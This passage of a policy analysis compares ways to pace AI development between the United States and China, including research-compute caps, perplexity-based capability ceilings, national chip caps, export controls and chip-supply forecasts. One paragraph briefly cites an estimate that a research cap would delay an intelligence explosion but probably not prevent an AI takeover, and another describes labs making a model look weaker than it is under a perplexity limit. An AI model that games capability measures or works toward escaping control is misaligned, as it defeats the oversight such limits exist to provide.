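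The longer that delay, the larger the lead can get. If Chinese labs obtain every American improvement after nine months and efficiency triples each year, American models have about 2.3 times the effective compute of Chinese ones. The lead stays at that size no matter how many chips the United States has. A two-year delay would give a ninefold lead, almost as large as the lead the ceiling removed.

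Published estimates of the overall gap between the countries' models are mostly shorter than that. In May 2026, Anthropic put the gap at several months or more and thought tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying could extend it to 12 to 24 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that such measures might put Chinese models up to nine months behind. These gaps also reflect larger American training runs, so the delay for algorithms alone is probably shorter.

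The gains can spread through distillation. In September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of extracting capabilities "worth billions" this way since 2024. According to Osmonbekov, the companies allegedly bought bulk subscriptions to American services and trained their models on the answers. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

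The more widely American companies use their surplus chips to deploy their best models, the more outputs Chinese labs can use for distillation. The companies could reserve those models for their own researchers, but they would give up revenue and much of the advantage in deployment. *America First* proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. If the share is high, American labs could slow Chinese ones just by holding back releases.

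Theft could spread the gains even faster. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts, and argues that government hackers could do much more. Parrack likewise warns that the American lead means little if China can copy the models or the secrets behind them overnight. A slower pace could give American labs time to improve their security.

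The labs do try to keep their methods secret. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks it has discoveries worth protecting, but the redactions don't show that it can protect them from a government.

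American labs also benefit from Chinese research. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found ways to cut the calculations in attention, the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the others, by a factor of ten. American labs can adopt any such method that Chinese labs publish and run it on nine times as many chips. This also helps their deployment, but under a ceiling it doesn't put their largest new models ahead.

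The research surplus probably gives the United States a modest lead under a ceiling. The lead could become large only if American labs kept secrets much better than they have so far.

### Caps on the share of computing spent on research

A per-run ceiling does not restrict experiments, so some researchers would limit those directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their computing and limit the share that goes to making models more capable. That share covers experiments, data generation, training and the AI systems that assist with them. In the paper's example, a company cuts this share from 64% to about 20% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%.

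Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration as AI systems improve their successors. They think the delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to prepare a stronger agreement. The square-root rule suggests a similar effect, since a 4.3-fold cut from 64% to 15% would slow research to just under half its former speed.

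A cap on the share slows both countries but preserves the ratio between them. The table applies several versions to the standing example, using the square-root rule and treating each country's chips as one programme.

| Rule | American research chips | Chinese research chips | American research speed compared with China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country uses half its chips | 4.5 million | 500,000 | 3.0 |
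| 15% cap in both countries | 1.35 million | 150,000 | 3.0 |
| 15% cap in the United States only | 1.35 million | 500,000 | 1.6 |
| 5% cap in the United States only | 450,000 | 500,000 | 0.9 |
| Both countries limited to 150,000 chips | 150,000 | 150,000 | 1.0 |

The United States therefore does better under a rule that limits both countries to the same percentage of their chips for research, and China does better under one that limits both to the same number. The percentage limit also moves chips from research to deployment, where the United States keeps its full ninefold advantage. It first restricts the country that uses the larger share of its chips for research, which may not be the country with more chips.

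Even if the United States alone capped research at 15% of its computing, it would still have 2.7 times China's research computing. But a leading American lab with a 3.5-fold computing advantage over a Chinese rival would fall slightly behind if it cut its research share from 64% to 15% while the rival stayed at 64%. Its research would then run at about 0.9 times the rival's speed. Parrack suggests that the United States could instead set its research computing at twice China's. In the running example, this would take 1 million chips, or 11% of American holdings, and give the United States about 1.4 times China's research speed.

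AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a stricter version for American companies. They would use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and eventually at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish most of the code and results from the safety research, so that it couldn't give them an advantage over competitors. This would also help Chinese labs. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of the computing directly on them. If the rule covered every American chip in the standing example, Chinese labs could read the results of research worth 450,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as their own half.

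Another option from AI Futures Project would bar companies from using AI models less than nine months old to help with AI research. If both countries followed this rule, American researchers would keep their lead in tools. If only the United States followed it, and China were no more than nine months behind, Chinese researchers would have AI assistants at least as good as the American ones. AI Futures Project still thinks it would be worthwhile for the United States to slow down without China, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

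### Research bans and ceilings on capability

Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise keep making permitted models more capable. If the ban were fully effective, the United States could use its surplus chips only for deployment, and no longer for experiments or for running AI researchers. China would have to stop its own work on efficiency, which has helped it compete with fewer chips. But the United States would lose more, since it could otherwise use its surplus to rebuild a lead. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement gives up the American lead in AI technology.

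A ceiling on capability would let research continue but limit what labs could do with the results. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI has published for its own models. A minimum perplexity would restrict a model that predicts text very well, even if training it took little computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR who prefers perplexity to computing alone for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

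An effective capability ceiling tightens every year in terms of FLOP. If 10^26 FLOP is just enough to reach the permitted level today and efficiency triples annually, a developer needs about 3.3×10^25 next year and 1.1×10^25 the year after. The ceiling would stop American labs first, because their models are ahead, while Chinese labs could keep improving until they reached the same level. The United States couldn't use better algorithms to get ahead again, as it could under a per-run ceiling. Apart from deployment, an effective capability ceiling is therefore worse for the United States than a per-run ceiling. An agreement among American labs alone would not restrict Chinese labs.

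Perplexity, however, misses much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, Kaplan (2026) points out that perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, and the country with more chips could do the most. Such a limit would therefore be considerably better for the United States than one on a model's full abilities.

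Developers could also manipulate perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it might pass as weaker than it was. They still consider a perplexity limit worthwhile, though less effective than other ways of slowing AI.

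Lorica reports another objection from Anthropic, that labs could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. When the signatories raised the limit, American labs would have nine times as many chips on which to use those methods, and would probably have found more of them.

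## How a cap on national chip holdings works and what distribution it fixes

A limit on single training runs leaves the United States with nine times as many chips as China. A cap on national chip holdings restricts how many chips each country may have, so it could preserve, widen or remove the American lead, depending on the limit negotiators set for each country.

No version of the cap would restrict how a country divided its computing between experiments, training runs and users' requests. If holdings were frozen at the levels in this report's running example, the United States could still train a model with 2.8×10^28 FLOP by using all 9 million of its chips for 90 days, and China could train one with 3.1×10^27 FLOP by doing the same with its own chips. Each run would be about 30 times the size of the country's largest so far.

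### Five ways to set the cap

The table applies five possible rules to the standing example, with chips in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Rule | American limit | Chinese limit | Compute ratio at the limits | American change | Chinese change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each country gives up half its chips | 4.5 | 0.5 | 9 to 1 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| Each country gives up 500,000 chips | 8.5 | 0.5 | 17 to 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
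| Common ceiling of 3 million | 3 | 3 | 1 to 1 | −6 | up to +2 |
| Negotiated 5 to 3 split of 8 million | 5 | 3 | 1.7 to 1 | −4 | up to +2 |

Only the freeze and the proportional cut preserve the existing distribution. Cutting the same number of chips from each country nearly doubles the American lead. The common ceiling removes the lead. The 5 to 3 split, the ratio the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set between American and Japanese battleship tonnage, removes most of the lead. The usual claim that stock caps favour the United States is therefore true of only some caps.

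Two numbers describe any of these rules, the combined total T and the ratio r between the two limits:

American limit = T × r ÷ (r + 1)

Chinese limit = T ÷ (r + 1)

The total of the two caps determines how much computing the countries have between them, and so how much the agreement slows AI, while the ratio determines how that computing is divided. A government that badly wants a lower total might accept a worse ratio to get it.

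By the square-root rule for research speed, American research would run 3 times as fast as China's under the freeze or the halving, and 1.3 times as fast under the 5 to 3 split. Under the common ceiling, the two would run at the same speed if China filled its allowance.

A proportional cut can still hurt the smaller holder more, because some tasks need a fixed number of chips. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 320,000 H100-equivalents. After the halving, that is 7% of the United States' 4.5 million but 64% of China's 500,000. The United States could train such a model without much disruption, while China would have to give up most of its other AI work for three months to do the same.

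American companies would bear most of the financial loss from the cuts. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, implies a price of about $25,000 for a new H100. At that price, the 6 million chips that the United States would give up under the common ceiling cost about $150 billion. Halving both countries' stocks would cost American owners about $110 billion and Chinese owners about $12.5 billion. The real losses would probably be smaller because newer chips are cheaper for the same performance, but the US government would still have to compensate the companies or persuade them to accept the loss.

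A common ceiling, like a per-run ceiling, sets the same number for both countries. At any level between 1 million and 9 million, it forces only the United States to cut. But China can't use its new allowance until it gets the chips. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 Nvidia H200s in 2026. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so at that rate China would need about five years to add 2 million H100-equivalents. Until then, the ratio of American to Chinese holdings would be between 3 to 1 and parity. China would therefore want any agreement that raised its allowance to include a right to buy chips, because American export controls currently restrict such purchases.

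### Counting chips or their performance

The simplest cap would limit the number of chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Estimates based on performance put the ratio at around 9 to 1 because American chips are faster on average.

A cap that counts chips by number favours the country with better chips. Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, which AI Frontiers described in April 2026 as China's best chip. CSIS counts Nvidia's newer GB300 as about 3.8 H100s. If both countries could hold 3 million chips of any kind, an American stock of GB300s would be equal to 11.4 million H100s and a Chinese stock of 910Cs to about 2.3 million, giving the United States a lead of about 5 to 1.

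Huawei already makes up for slower chips by using more of them. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system outperforms Nvidia's NVL72 on a single-server benchmark but uses more than five times as many chips. A cap on the number of chips would stop China from doing this on a national scale, while a cap on their combined performance would allow it. China could power the extra chips, since the letter quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that chips, not electricity, limit China.

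A freeze on the number of chips could help China, however, if it gained access to the best foreign chips. China could then replace its slower chips until they were as good as America's, and the American lead in total performance would fall from 9 to 1 towards 3 to 1, the ratio of chip numbers that CSIS found.

Scher and colleagues count by performance. Their draft agreement doesn't cap national totals, but it contains many of the counting rules that a cap would need. It defines an H100-equivalent using total processing performance (TPP), a measure that American export rules also use:

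TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 494.5 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,824. Because the formula multiplies by the number of bits, a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long has the same TPP.

The formula leaves out memory, so Nvidia's H20, which is slow at arithmetic but good at serving users, would count as only about 0.15 H100-equivalents. A country with a limit of 1 million H100-equivalents could hold about 6.7 million H20s, which could do several times as much deployment work as 1 million H100s. Both countries could exploit this, but China would gain more because the American surplus matters most in deployment. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a monitored cluster as any group of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. A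 national cap could likewise set separate limits on computing power and memory.

### Replacing old chips

AI chips typically last only a few years, so a long agreement has to allow replacements. If the agreement caps the number of chips, replacement can turn a freeze into rapid growth. Suppose all 10 million chips in the standing example are H100s and each country may replace them one for one. The United States could install 9 million GB300s, worth 34 million H100-equivalents. If China could get only 910Cs, its stock would shrink to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and the US-to-China ratio would rise from 9:1 to 45:1.

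If the cap were measured by performance, the United States could replace its 9 million H100s with only about 2.4 million GB300s, which would save electricity and space but add no arithmetic speed.

China would also need a source of replacement chips. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that foreign companies made about half the chips China holds. If chips last five years, maintaining a stock of 1 million H100-equivalents takes 200,000 a year, about half of CNAS's estimate of China's 2026 output. China's real stock is closer to 2 million, which would take 400,000 a year, slightly more than that entire output. China could therefore barely maintain its real holdings under a freeze without buying from abroad. If its output were lower or its chips wore out sooner, its stock would shrink while America's stayed the same.

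The agreement must also specify when an old chip stops counting towards the cap. Otherwise a company could declare its chips retired, install new ones and keep both. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. They would also let the United States and China jointly limit annual chip production to a level that allows replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications", whereas a strict freeze would not allow the expansion.

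### Chips abroad and rented chips

A cap on the chips inside each country's borders would be easy for a rich company to avoid. An American company could build its next data centre in Norway or the United Arab Emirates, and the chips would count towards neither the American nor the Chinese limit. If American companies kept half their chips abroad, a limit of 9 million chips inside the United States would let them own 18 million. They could also sell any chips above the limit to a buyer in a third country and rent them back.

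Chinese companies could build abroad too, but they would have trouble getting American chips for those sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said in May 2026 that exporters need a licence to supply chips to any company headquartered in China or with a parent company there, even if the chips are going elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reported that this guidance followed questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. As long as the controls work, a cap that counts chips by location mainly helps the United States.

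A cap by ownership would stop both countries from expanding their holdings abroad, and it would start from a higher American share than a cap by location. In a freeze, Washington would therefore have to choose between a larger recorded share and room to grow abroad. American export controls already depend partly on where a company has its headquarters, so Washington could hardly object in principle if China proposed the same test for a mutual cap.

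The country that owns a chip may not be the one using it. If Chinese companies rented 1 million of the 9 million American chips in the running example, about as many as ChinaTalk estimates they use abroad, the United States would use 8 million chips and China 2 million, a ratio of 4 to 1. A freeze based on ownership would allow this, but a cap based on use would require China to give up the rented chips or an equal number of its own.

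Neither way of counting rented chips is quite fair. Rented chips run Chinese models as well as any other chips do, but their owner or the American government can cut off access, so they are worth less to Beijing than chips in China. One solution would be to count a rented chip partly against each country. Another would be to count it fully against both, which would discourage cross-border rental. The amount of rented capacity is large enough to matter in a negotiation. CSIS expected ByteDance alone to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, out of a national total of about 3,500.

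### Chips that nobody has installed

A cap that counted only chips in use would let a country stockpile more in warehouses. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* notes that Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in its inventory in January 2026. That is 8% of the American stock in the running example, but 70% of the Chinese stock. Nvidia, AMD and most other leading designers of AI chips are American, so leaving unsold chips out of the cap would help the United States.

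China could exploit such a gap too. CNAS says Huawei probably used another Chinese company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC for its Ascend 910B processor. These chips need memory and packaging before they can do useful AI work, so a count of finished products would miss any unfinished chips that Huawei had set aside.

Scher and colleagues would track new processors and high-bandwidth memory from the factory until their owners installed them in a declared data centre. A stock cap could use the same records to count each chip from the day it was made. Negotiators would still have to decide which country's limit applied to an American-designed chip awaiting a buyer in a Taiwanese warehouse. Counting it against the United States' limit would give Washington a reason to stop Nvidia from building up unsold stock.

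### Quantity limits that the United States has imposed alone

The United States has already written several rules that limit amounts of computing, all measured in TPP. Officials can therefore turn a quantity limit into law, though none of these rules restricts American holdings.

The first was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. According to CSIS, it gave 18 countries unrestricted access to advanced chips and almost entirely barred China and other countries under American arms embargoes from getting them. Each country in the middle tier could import a total of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027, and the limit was the same for India as for Yemen. American companies with a general authorisation to build abroad had to keep at least half their computing in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

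The caps had large exceptions. A buyer could get up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these didn't count towards the national limit, so 30 such buyers could double their country's allowance. Companies that met strict security conditions could apply for up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027.

The caps would have permitted the same amount of computing power even as chips improved. CSIS points out that 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,000 GB300s, and argues that the caps would have become more restrictive over time. But the capped countries would have fallen behind only because the United States and its allies could keep adding computing power.

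The rule aimed to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it put at 10^26 FLOP. But 49,901 H100-equivalents could complete a run of that size in about two months at 40% utilisation. The cap would have stopped such a run only if the country had divided its chips among many owners or needed them for other work. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

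The rule for H200s applies to China directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, or about 1.3 H100-equivalents each. For each product, the total TPP exported to China may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received since it went on sale. Chinese-owned companies outside China still face a presumption of denial, so a company might get a licence for a data centre in Shanghai but not for one in Singapore.

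CNAS calculates that the rule would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, or 2.3 million if Washington allowed exports of every chip that qualifies. In the standing example, adding 900,000 would lower the compute ratio from 9 to 1 to 4.7 to 1. Both countries have more chips than in the example, so the real effect would be smaller: on Epoch AI's counts, including smuggled chips, the ratio would fall from about 8 to 1 to a little over 5 to 1.

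The 50% limit applies to each product, not to China's total stock, so holdings could still shift substantially toward China if Washington extended the limit to new chip generations. In the running example, if American companies bought 9 million more chips and China bought half as many of the same kinds, the totals would be 18 million and 5.5 million. The ratio would fall from 9:1 to 3.3:1.

China may also choose not to use its quota. CNAS cites reports that Chinese customs officials told agents H200s couldn't enter the country, and that Beijing told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Such restrictions protect demand for Huawei's chips. But Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, over twice as many as CNAS estimates the rule would allow.

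Until late 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips that they couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that selling computing over a network wasn't an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. The bureau says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

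According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another listed country. This threshold equals about 758 H100-equivalents, enough for a 90-day run of 2.4×10^24 FLOP. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Those that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

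The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group of data centres, so it doesn't cap China's total. Without a licence, Chinese companies would have to spread their work over more than 1,300 unlinked sites to rent the 1 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates. That is hardly practical for large-scale training, although it would be easier for serving users. The rule's effect on the compute ratio will depend mostly on how many licences the bureau grants.

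### Exporting to a target ratio

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan, writing for AI Frontiers, propose that Washington manage exports by the overall compute ratio instead of product by product. They think a limit of half of American sales is too generous and suggest a ratio of about 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below their estimate of the current one. They would also allow only chips about as good as those China can already mass-produce, so that Nvidia could compete with Huawei without letting Chinese labs benefit from faster American progress.

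The permitted exports follow from a subtraction:

permitted exports = American stock ÷ target ratio − Chinese stock

In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2025) suggested a stricter target, keeping China's total, including the chips it makes itself, to at most 10% of America's. A later bill from the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, would create a presumption against exports that took adversaries' AI hardware above 5% of the American total (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, 2026). The table applies each target to the standing example.

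| Target | Largest Chinese stock | Room for exports |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 1,125,000 | 125,000 |
| 9 to 1 | 1,000,000 | None |
| 10 to 1 (10%) | 900,000 | None, as China is 100,000 over |
| 20 to 1 (5%) | 450,000 | None, as China is 550,000 over |

The number of chips that could be exported depends heavily on the estimate of China's stock. If the United States has 9 million chips and the true ratio is 12 to 1, the top of AI Frontiers' range, China has only 750,000, and a target of 8 to 1 would permit exports of 375,000, three times as many as in the table. Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that the government will get the number wrong and must decide which mistake it prefers. They also warn against Moolenaar's idea of a single yearly estimate, because one error would affect a whole year of orders and the chips would remain in use for several years.

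Washington can refuse exports but can't stop Huawei from making chips. If China added a year's domestic output of 390,000 chips, the ratio in the standing example would drop to 6.5 to 1 without any exports. To restore it to 9 to 1, American companies would have to install another 3.5 million chips.

### How a mutual cap would differ

A target ratio and a mutual freeze can aim for the same 9 to 1 split, but only the freeze limits the total. Under a target ratio, if the United States doubled its stock to 18 million chips, Washington could let China's rise to 2 million. American chip makers would then have a reason to support faster building at home, since every nine chips installed there would let them export one more to China. A freeze would hold both countries at their current levels, for a total of 10 million.

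Export rules also apply only to new sales, while a mutual cap would cover the chips China already has and those it makes. Under a cap, China would have to declare its stock, including smuggled chips, and limit its own factories. It has no reason to do that for an export rule it did not help write. CNAS describes the H200 rule as a statement of current policy that the administration can change at any time, and the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule after only about four months.

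In return, China would get a limit on American holdings. Beijing would find it hard to accept a 9 to 1 freeze permanently, but the export rules already try to keep China about that far behind while leaving the United States free to build as many chips as it can. The United States could agree to a freeze without relaxing its export controls, except to let China import replacement chips it couldn't make itself. For a 5 to 3 split, the United States would have to give up 4 million of its own chips and let China acquire 2 million more, which would reverse the policy it has pursued since 2022.

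## Who gives up more once growth is counted

A freeze takes no chips away from either country, so measured against today's holdings it costs nothing. Its real cost is the chips that each country would otherwise have added. In the standing example the United States has 9 chips for every Chinese one, and the ratio without an agreement depends on how fast each stock would have grown:

ratio without an agreement = current ratio × (American growth factor ÷ Chinese growth factor)^years

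A growth factor of 2 means that a country's stock doubles each year. For the United States, 2.5 is reasonable because it matches the nine-month doubling time that Epoch AI finds for new computing capacity worldwide, though growth was about sixfold in 2023. Those figures are for sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. China's growth is much harder to predict, so the table compares two cases over two years, with chips in millions of H100-equivalents.

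| | China's stock doubles each year | China's stock quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| American holdings without a freeze | 56 | 56 |
| Chinese holdings without a freeze | 4 | 16 |
| Compute ratio without a freeze | 14 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Share of its future stock the United States gives up | 84% | 84% |
| Share of its future stock China gives up | 75% | 94% |

A freeze at 9 to 1 keeps China from falling further behind if its stock would otherwise have only doubled each year. If its stock would have quadrupled each year, the freeze preserves an American lead that would have shrunk. The United States gives up more chips in both cases, 47 million against China's 3 million or 15 million, but a government worried about its rival will probably care more about the ratio between the two stocks.

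### Which case is nearer

The ratio of US to Chinese compute rises whenever the United States adds more than nine chips for each one China adds. Most forecasts instead compare the two countries' chip makers, and by that measure China is far behind.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire projects that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, while Nvidia's output starts at 4.5 million and grows by half each year. Huawei falls further behind even though its chip count at least doubles each year, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire wants to keep export controls and chose assumptions that favour Huawei, to show that it would fall behind anyway. If Huawei makes half as many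 chips, it produces under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

*Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, 2025), cites public estimates that American firms would produce at least 20 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2025 and at least 50 times as much in 2026. Phillips-Robins is less worried about exports than McGuire, and thinks a few hundred thousand H200s would leave the American lead largely intact but several million could upend it.

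McGuire made these projections in late 2025, and newer estimates put Huawei's output higher than most analysts expected then. McGuire described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's at the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's computing power is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, almost exactly what McGuire projected. Epoch AI makes no recommendation about export controls, though it attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to them.

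Production is only part of what China adds. A rough total for 2026 also has to include other Chinese makers, smuggling and licensed imports:

| Source of new Chinese chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | 220,000 |
| Smuggling | 312,000 |
| Licensed Nvidia chips | 100,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million |

The second row follows from Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese production. The third row assumes that smuggling continued at the rate ChinaTalk estimates for 2025, which is more than double the 140,000 of the year before. That estimate is fragile, since ChinaTalk raised it from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single plot to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

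China has imported few licensed American chips so far. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of American export controls, told Congress that the quantity was "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Sales then picked up. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, or about 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. But by November it had stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast.

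Chinese companies held about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so adding 1.5 million would multiply their stock by about 1.8. The five largest American owners started with about 14 million. If 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to the United States, the same share as for all AI computing since 2022, that adds almost 17 million. Google's own AI chips add at least 3 million more, since Epoch AI estimates that their supplier, Broadcom, shipped 1 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter and 2 million in the third. The American stock would then grow about 2.4-fold, and its ratio to China's would rise from about 8 to 1 to about 10 to 1. This is close to the case in which China's stock doubles.

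### Why Chinese growth may slow before it speeds up

China may not be able to repeat even this growth in 2027, because much of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips it expects from Huawei, 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply, 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

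Even 240,000 may be too many. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reports that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume as of late November, and that Huawei was shipping its own without saying who made it. The processors are less of a problem. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, would expand its advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 80,000 in 2027 and stop being the bottleneck.

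Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, according to Epoch AI, while Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million. If China kept adding 1.5 million from all sources in each of 2027 and 2028, its stock would grow only about 1.4-fold a year. With the American stock growing 2.5-fold a year, the ratio of American to Chinese chips in the standing example would then reach almost 30 to 1 after two years.

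There is some evidence of faster growth. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon, one of Huawei's Chinese competitors, planned to more than triple its output to 500,000 chips in 2026. But Cambricon's chips are slow, and at ChinaTalk's conversion rate 500,000 equal only about 130,000 H100s. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has also moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, though Huawei admits that it can't meet demand.

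China would have to add about 27 million H100-equivalents in two years for its real holdings to quadruple twice. That is more than Nvidia's output in 2026. Smuggling couldn't make up the difference. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles in 2028 ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories supply to it, at a cost of over $40 billion, and calls it implausible. Even then, Huawei would make only about 11 million H100-equivalents that year.

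The doubling case is therefore much closer to the evidence, and may even be generous to China. On current trends, a freeze would help China compared with no freeze. Most of these forecasts come from American organisations, several of which want tight export controls, and forecasters have underestimated Huawei's production before. But Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would have to be several times too low to change the conclusion.

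### What export controls change

That conclusion depends on the United States keeping its export controls if there is no agreement. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that without restrictions China would probably buy more than 2 million chips in a year. The American lead would shrink from over 10:1 to between 5:1 and 1.2:1.

McGuire considers even larger sales of the ageing H200, with 3 million in the first year and 4.5 million in the second. If these came on top of the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that China now gets each year from its own factories and smuggling, its stock would grow about 3.5-fold in the first year, from 1.8 million to 6.2 million, but would only double in the second. Using the American growth estimated above, the ratio would fall from about 8 to 1 at the start to 5.4 to 1 after the first year, then rise to about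 7 to 1 after the second. A freeze would therefore suit Beijing best right after the first year, when the ratio would be lowest.

Lifting the controls might not lead to sales on that scale. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western hardware for at least the next few years, mainly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable, but Beijing also restricts imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that American licences allow each approved Chinese company up to about 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

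What someone thinks of export controls should therefore affect what they think of a freeze. Someone who agrees with McGuire that the controls work should see a freeze at 9 to 1 as a concession to China, because the American lead would otherwise grow. CNAS similarly argues that the lead widens if American computing keeps tripling each year while chip exports to China stay fixed. Someone who expects Washington to relax the controls, or smugglers to defeat them, has more reason to want a treaty that fixes the current ratio.

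Controls on finished chips matter less under a freeze, because China could import only replacements. By CNAS's January estimate, China could barely have made enough replacements itself, but Epoch AI's newer estimate of Chinese production is about three times as high. Even without foreign HBM, Huawei's 2026 output would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough to replace the chips that wear out each year.

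The export controls would matter more under a cap that let China grow. In the standing example, the common ceiling of 3 million chips would let China add 2 million. That would take a little under two years at China's 2026 production rate, or about four years if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory and other makers added nothing. With free access to American chips, it might take only one year.

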